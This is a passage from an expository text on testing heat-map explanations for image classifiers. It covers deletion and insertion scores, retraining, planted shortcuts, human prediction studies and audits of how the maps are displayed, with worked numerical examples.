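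Researchers can test whether the highlighted pixels matter by removing them. To compute the *deletion* score, they replace the pixels one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and record the network's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is low when the output falls quickly, which suggests that the map put the important pixels first. For the *insertion* score, they start with every pixel replaced and restore the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

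Something has to go in the place of a removed pixel, and this choice matters even for a linear model with three pixels. Let the output be

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$$

and let the pixel values be 9, 3 and 1. The output is 9 + 6 + 3 = 18. Gradient times input gives attributions of 9, 6 and 3, so it ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3. The gradient gives 1, 2 and 3, which is the reverse order.

Suppose the test replaces pixels with zero. If it follows the ranking from gradient times input, the output falls to 9, then 3, then 0, for a total of 12. If it follows the ranking from the gradient, the output falls to 15, then 9, then 0, for a total of 24. Gradient times input scores better because its total is lower.

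If the test instead adds random noise that averages −0.5, changing a pixel lowers the output by an average of half the pixel's weight, regardless of the pixel's value. Changing pixels in the order of gradient times input gives average outputs of 17.5, 16.5 and 15, for a total of 49. Changing them in the order of the gradient gives 16.5, 15.5 and 15, for a total of 47, so the gradient scores better on this test.

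| Attribution | Deletion, zero (lower is better) | Insertion, zero (higher is better) | Deletion, noise (lower is better) | Insertion, noise (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | **12** | **42** | 49 | 50 |
| Gradient | 24 | 30 | **47** | **52** |

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generalise this result. They prove that, for any linear model, zero replacement gives the best scores to gradient times input and related methods, including integrated gradients with a zero reference. They also argue that adding noise between 0 and 1 favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, but the sign seems to be wrong. Such noise averages +0.5, so it raises the output of the three-pixel model, and disturbing the smallest weight first gives the lowest deletion score. The claim holds for noise with a negative average, and their broader conclusion, that the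 replacement determines which method is best, is correct either way.

Suppose a deletion test on a linear model with weights $w_i$ replaces each removed pixel with a fixed value $m$. Removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - m)$, so the best order starts with the pixels for which this number is largest. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give pixel $i$ this same number when their reference is $m$. An attribution that uses the same reference as the test therefore gets the best score. Sturmfels and colleagues saw something similar in a real network, where a blurred reference did well when the test removed pixels by blurring.

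### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, using more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. They removed pixels in 11 ways. Some replaced the pixels with noise or a single colour, such as black or the collection's average colour, while others shuffled pixels within the image or scrambled its frequencies.

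The deletion rankings varied greatly depending on the replacement, so anyone promoting a method could choose a replacement that favours it. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this stability comes from a flaw.

Insertion starts with an image of pure noise or a single colour, which stays unlike a real photograph for many steps. To measure this, the researchers compared the network's internal activations for each altered image with those for its nearest neighbour among ordinary images. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal by the same measure, because deletion starts from the real photograph and the network's output usually collapses early.

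Insertion therefore mainly gives high scores to methods that need only a few steps to produce an image similar to those the network was trained on. A map that restores one compact, recognisable piece of the object will probably do this whatever fills the rest of the image. This could be a useful property, but a stable ranking based on how a network responds to strange images is not good evidence about how it classifies real ones. The stability may also not extend to other networks, since the insertion rankings varied more on a vision transformer, which has a different design.

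Blücher and colleagues (2024) proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a steadier measure. Picard and colleagues found that this difference still depended on the replacement. In the three-pixel example with zero replacement, the difference is 30 for gradient times input and 6 for the gradient. With noise, it is 1 for gradient times input and 5 for the gradient, so the order still reverses. Picard and colleagues suspect the earlier study found more stability because it didn't include replacements that remove a lot of information.

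### Removing information without making strange images

A good replacement should remove what the network can recognise while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured how much was removed by how far the network's output scores fell. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also made the images more unusual.

Some fills that look empty to people still affect a network's output. When the researchers replaced the whole image, the network still predicted a category with high confidence for most of the fills they tried. A deletion curve that ends on such an image partly measures the network's response to the fill.

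A generative model could fill in a realistic background instead, but it might put back what the test is meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. A correct heat map will highlight the snow, so the test deletes it. But the rest of the image still shows a dog in a wintry scene, so the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The network's answer doesn't change, so the correct map gets a poor score.

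Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement image for each network. They optimise an image until the activations just before the last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. The result removes more information than the standard replacements for a given degree of strangeness. This partly follows from the method, because the researchers measured removal by low output scores, and zero activations give the last layer no signal. Deletion scores for two networks would also be based on different replacements. The researchers add that the optimisation may not find the best image.

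### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) argued that when accuracy falls after pixels are deleted, nobody can tell whether the network lost information it needed or just performs poorly on unfamiliar images. Their remedy, an older one called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect missing information.

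Retraining takes a lot of computation. Each attribution method needs a new network for every share of pixels removed, and each training run has to be repeated because results vary. Ten methods, five shares and three repeats would require 150 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

The retrained network also differs from the one that the heat map explained. Suppose either of a cat's ears is enough to identify it, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left ear. When the researchers delete that ear from every image and retrain, the new network learns to use the right ear and its accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score. The new network could also learn from the shape of the deleted area, for example by recognising a cat from a cat-shaped gap. ROAR therefore measures how much useful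 information a set of pixels holds for some network, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

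## Tests with known answers and tests of the finished display

Deletion and retraining tests are limited because nobody knows beforehand which pixels the network relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a signal in the training data, confirming that the trained network uses it, and checking whether the explanation shows it.

### Planting a signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

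A network trained on these images could still ignore the tag. To check for this, the researchers took untagged images that the network had placed in another category, added the tag and measured how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every shortcut and category.

They then made heat maps for tagged images and compared them with an ideal map in which only the tag is bright. They measured the similarity with SSIM, an index that Adebayo had also used in the randomisation tests.

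| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for networks that use the tag look less good when compared with the scores for normal networks. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the "only the tag matters" map slightly more when the network ignored the tag than when the network used it. Someone who saw such a map could wrongly conclude that a normal network relies on the tag. Part of the problem may be SSIM, since the ideal map is dark almost everywhere and any mostly dark map will resemble it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often people would be misled.

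None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing heat maps of untagged images between the two kinds of network. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that no one would detect the shortcut from these maps.

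By the paper's rule of thumb, however, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. The conclusion still seems right, because the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and an unusual map of an untagged image would not point to the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. They told some participants about possible shortcuts. One display was TCAV, which measures how strongly a category depends on a user-supplied concept. Another listed the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

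| Display | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more doubtful about the faulty network, but only as far as the midpoint of the scale. The training images made them equally doubtful about the normal network. Only people who used TCAV and already knew about possible shortcuts had a median rating on the side of rejection.

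*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. The two papers could both be right, because an explanation might contain traces of a shortcut that a computer can detect across many images but a person looking at a few would miss.

### Changing the task instead of the image

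Adding a tag alters the image, so a method might do well only because the tag looks out of place. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* avoids this problem by leaving the brain scans of about 45,000 people unaltered and changing what the networks have to predict.

One task used the volume of the caudate, a small structure deep in the brain. People with larger heads tend to have a larger caudate, so a network could estimate its volume without using the part of the scan that shows it. To prevent this, the researchers summarised measurements of other brain structures with PCA and used the components to predict the caudate's volume. They then trained a network to use the scan to estimate the difference between the actual and predicted volumes.

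To confirm that the signal was in the caudate, the researchers blanked out that region in every scan and trained a new network. It explained 0.03 of the variation, down from 0.88. They did the same for nine other measurements, and the share explained fell to 0.04 or less for all except the brain stem, where it fell from 0.77 to only 0.31.

The table shows results for eight of the measurements. A method "found" the region if it ranked that region among the three most important in the brain. A "false alarm" is a map with strong attributions more than 2 cm outside the region. The table includes one of the study's four composite versions of LRP, all of which had much higher false-alarm rates than SmoothGrad on nearly every task.

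| What the network predicts | Grad-CAM found it | SmoothGrad found it | LRP false alarms | SmoothGrad false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
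| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM and LRP are also the methods that brain researchers use most, according to the two surveys the paper draws on. Computing Grad-CAM's map from an earlier layer, which has a finer grid, did not solve the problem.

The study treats attributions far outside the region as errors, but they may not be. Suppose the measured volume is $l + g$, where $l$ is specific to the caudate, $g$ comes from head size, and the two are independent. The network has to predict $l$. To do this perfectly, it would have to estimate $g$ from other parts of the brain and subtract it from the measured volume. A faithful map would then highlight those parts as well. The masking check would not reveal this, because $g$ alone contains no information about $l$.

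The paper acknowledges this possibility but argues that maps in medicine should give priority to regions directly related to the prediction. That is a reasonable view of what doctors need, but it doesn't make the other attributions unfaithful. Some of the attributions counted as LRP's false alarms could therefore be faithful. This possibility doesn't explain why Grad-CAM never found the putamen, which the network needed to do the task.

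The results also depend on how the researchers processed the maps. They took absolute values, smoothed each map over 4 mm, scaled it by its 99th percentile and kept only the brightest 1%, the cut-off that scored best. They report that choosing the best cut-off separately for each task and method would not have changed the ranking of the methods, but this does not show whether the smoothing or the absolute values affected it. The cut-off could also remove faint attributions spread across the brain, such as clues to head size. The good results therefore apply to SmoothGrad maps after this processing, and a doctor looking at a raw SmoothGrad map would see something quite different.

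### From planted signals to natural ones

A method that passes on one kind of data may fail on another. When the neuroimaging researchers applied the same methods to 7,769 ordinary photographs, the ranking roughly reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse. The paper attributes this to the fact that the methods were developed and tuned on photographs.

That explanation is plausible, but the test changed along with the data. For the photographs, the outline of the object was treated as the right answer, but nobody had confirmed that the network used only the object. A method could score well by finding objects, even if it didn't faithfully show what the network used.

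Planted signals are also easier to find than many natural ones. A tag is small, sharp and almost perfectly predictive. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. A scanner might leave faint traces across the whole image, which would be more like the blurred background than the tag.

If a method fails to find an easy signal, that is therefore strong evidence against using it on similar data, but finding the signal is much weaker evidence in its favour.

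The neuroimaging researchers also tried the methods on a question with no known answer. They had trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, and wanted to know how signs of multiple sclerosis in 142 patients affected its estimates. LRP and Grad-CAM suggested that enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, raised the network's age estimates. SmoothGrad and gradient times input suggested that the network gave the ventricles less weight in these patients. SmoothGrad's better record in the planted tests is a reason to favour its result, but doesn't prove that it is correct.

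### Can people use the explanation to predict anything?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to the person looking at it. Prediction tests measure whether people who see an explanation can predict what the network will do, or tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 such studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to understand: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of an image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with parts of training images.

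In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the images were of birds, and the researchers removed the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

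| Display (birds) | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Right choice of four, network correct | Right choice of four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

If a network is right 80% of the time, someone who accepted only the predictions that Grad-CAM maps made convincing would be right about 81% of the time, so the maps would hardly help. Grad-CAM did help people choose between four answers when the network was correct, but they did no better than guessing when the network was wrong, which is when they most need help.

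BagNet's heat maps are faithful by design because the network chooses the category whose map has the highest total. But people could not add up the colours by eye. Those trying to identify which of four maps belonged to the network's answer succeeded only 50.4% of the time when the network was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong.

People still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. Three standard measures of how well a heat map locates an object were almost unrelated to people's confidence in the predictions.

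*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's comparison between displays for dividing the matching image parts by category and hiding their activation values, which is not how part-prototype networks reach a decision. The criticism is fair, and it means the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results apply to simplified displays. It does not affect the Grad-CAM results.

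In HIVE, people could see the explanations while they answered. An explanation could help them by giving away the answer, for example with a red border for one category and a blue border for the other, without teaching them how the network works. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) prevented this by removing the explanations before the test. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and heat maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps. The study recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723.

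In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that look much alike to non-experts. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox. Each score in the table is people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

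| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map, made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

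With Grad-CAM, people's average accuracy on huskies and wolves rose from about 62% to 82%. The control map did not help, so the gain did not come just from having an extra picture. This is some of the best evidence that heat maps can teach people something.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' shape, colour or size. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, and the fox task may have differed from the others in other ways that mattered.

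Deletion scores did not predict which maps would be useful, and maps with better scores may even have been slightly less useful. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) in which heat maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. Together, the results suggest that heat maps help when the cause is easy to see once someone points to it, such as a snowy background, and are much less likely to help when the categories differ in fine details.

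### Three principles for the picture

All these experiments tested each explanation in only one visual form. A different form could have changed the results, so the display itself also needs testing.

*An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) proposes three principles for any visualisation. Let $D$ be the data, $r$ a way of storing them in a computer, and $v$ the procedure that draws the picture.

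1. *Irrelevant changes should not show.* If $r_1$ and $r_2$ store the same data in different ways, then $v(r_1(D))$ and $v(r_2(D))$ should be the same picture.
2. *Different data should look different.* If $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ, their pictures should differ too.
3. *Important changes should have matching visible changes.* If something in the data doubles, viewers should be able to see a corresponding increase.

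They developed these principles for visualisation in general, but each one can be turned into a test for an explanation display.

One test is to **reorder the data**. Row order usually means nothing, so shuffling the rows should not change the picture. In a crowded scatter plot, though, the dots drawn last cover the others. If 1,000 red and 1,000 blue dots occupy the same area, the plot may look mostly blue because the blue rows came last. Shuffling can also change the attributions themselves, for example if the software uses the first 100 rows as its background sample.

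**Changing the random seed** can show whether a map depends on the random noise that SmoothGrad adds. The neuroimaging study averaged over 20 noisy copies of each scan. Suppose two regions have true averages of 1.0 and 0.9, and each varies independently between copies with a standard deviation of 0.5. After averaging 20 copies, the difference between the regions has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 0.16, so the weaker region would appear brighter with about 26% of seeds. With 2,000 copies, this would almost never happen.

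A t-SNE plot can rotate or flip when the random seed changes, so it is more useful to check whether the conclusion stays the same than whether the picture does. This test applies only to seeds used for the explanation, because retraining with a new seed produces a different network, whose explanation may rightly differ.

**Dividing every attribution by 100** is a large change in the data, so it should be visible in the finished display. A heat map scaled to its own range fails this test unless it has a colour bar with numbers.

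One test of the finished display is to double one region's attribution and see how the image changes. Suppose two regions have attributions of 0.8 and 0.4, and the software divides by the maximum, so it draws them at brightness 1 and 0.5. Doubling the first attribution to 1.6 leaves that region at 1 but lowers the second to 0.25. The viewer sees the second region dim, although its attribution stayed the same and the first region's rose.

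### Mirages

In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) call a chart a *visualisation mirage* if it seems to support a conclusion until someone looks more closely. The cause can lie at any stage from collecting the data to reading the chart. The bar exam display is an example, because its accuracy figure looked impressive only without a comparison.

*Metamorphic testing*, a technique from software engineering, can find possible mirages automatically. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output. A programmer may not know the sine of 1.234, but can still check that the program gives the same answer for $\pi - 1.234$. Similarly, a computer can alter a chart's data or design and flag the chart if the picture changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change.

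This suits explanation displays because the correct picture is usually unknown. But the automatic tests check only the drawing stage, and a display they flag is worth checking again but may be correct.

### A small audit

A researcher can apply the same idea to a single conclusion by drawing one explanation in several reasonable ways and counting how many of the pictures support the conclusion.

In an invented example, an X-ray of 10,000 pixels shows a joint and a white label with black letters. A researcher has computed attributions for it, using an average image as the baseline.

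| Part of the image | Pixels and attributions |
|---|---|
| Label | 20 letter pixels at +12, 80 white pixels at +1 |
| Joint | 250 pixels at +4, 150 pixels at −4 |
| Everything else | 9,500 pixels at +0.1 |

The stated conclusion is that the joint matters more than the label. The researcher decides in advance that a picture supports this if the joint is brighter than the label on average. Two ways to treat signs, three caps and two ways to treat weak values give 12 settings. "Hide weak values" means blanking every pixel below half the highest value shown. The table gives the average brightness of the label and then the joint, before the final rescaling, with bold where the joint is brighter.

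| Signs and weak values | No cap | Cap at 99.9th percentile | Cap at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, show all | **3.2, 4.0** | **3.2, 4.0** | **1.6, 4.0** |
| Absolute values, hide weak values | 2.4, 0 | 2.4, 0 | **0.8, 4.0** |
| Positive values only, show all | 3.2, 2.5 | 3.2, 2.5 | **1.6, 2.5** |
| Positive values only, hide weak values | 2.4, 0 | 2.4, 0 | **0.8, 2.5** |

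Six of the 12 pictures support the conclusion, so a researcher who published only one of the 12 could have reported either answer without doing anything unusual.

The joint is brighter in six of the twelve settings, but this fraction is not the probability that the conclusion is true, because it depends on which settings are counted. Capping at the 99.9th percentile changes nothing here, so those four settings repeat the four without a cap, and leaving them out gives five of eight. It is better to report which choices change the answer. Here, the joint is always brighter with a cap at the 99th percentile. Without a cap, it is brighter only when the display uses absolute values and hides nothing.

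The signed totals are 320 for the label and 400 for the joint, so the joint contributes slightly more overall, but the label contributes far more for its size. Brightness alone could not settle which one "matters more", because the phrase could refer to either comparison.

An audit like this cannot detect an error that all the pictures share. If the researcher had computed integrated gradients against a black image, the black letters would have attributions of zero. If the other values stayed the same, the joint would be brighter in all 12 pictures, and the audit would fully support the conclusion even if the network relied mainly on the letters. Including several reference inputs among the settings could expose this error. Adding the label to other X-rays could also expose it, because the network's answers would change even though the letters stayed dark on every map.
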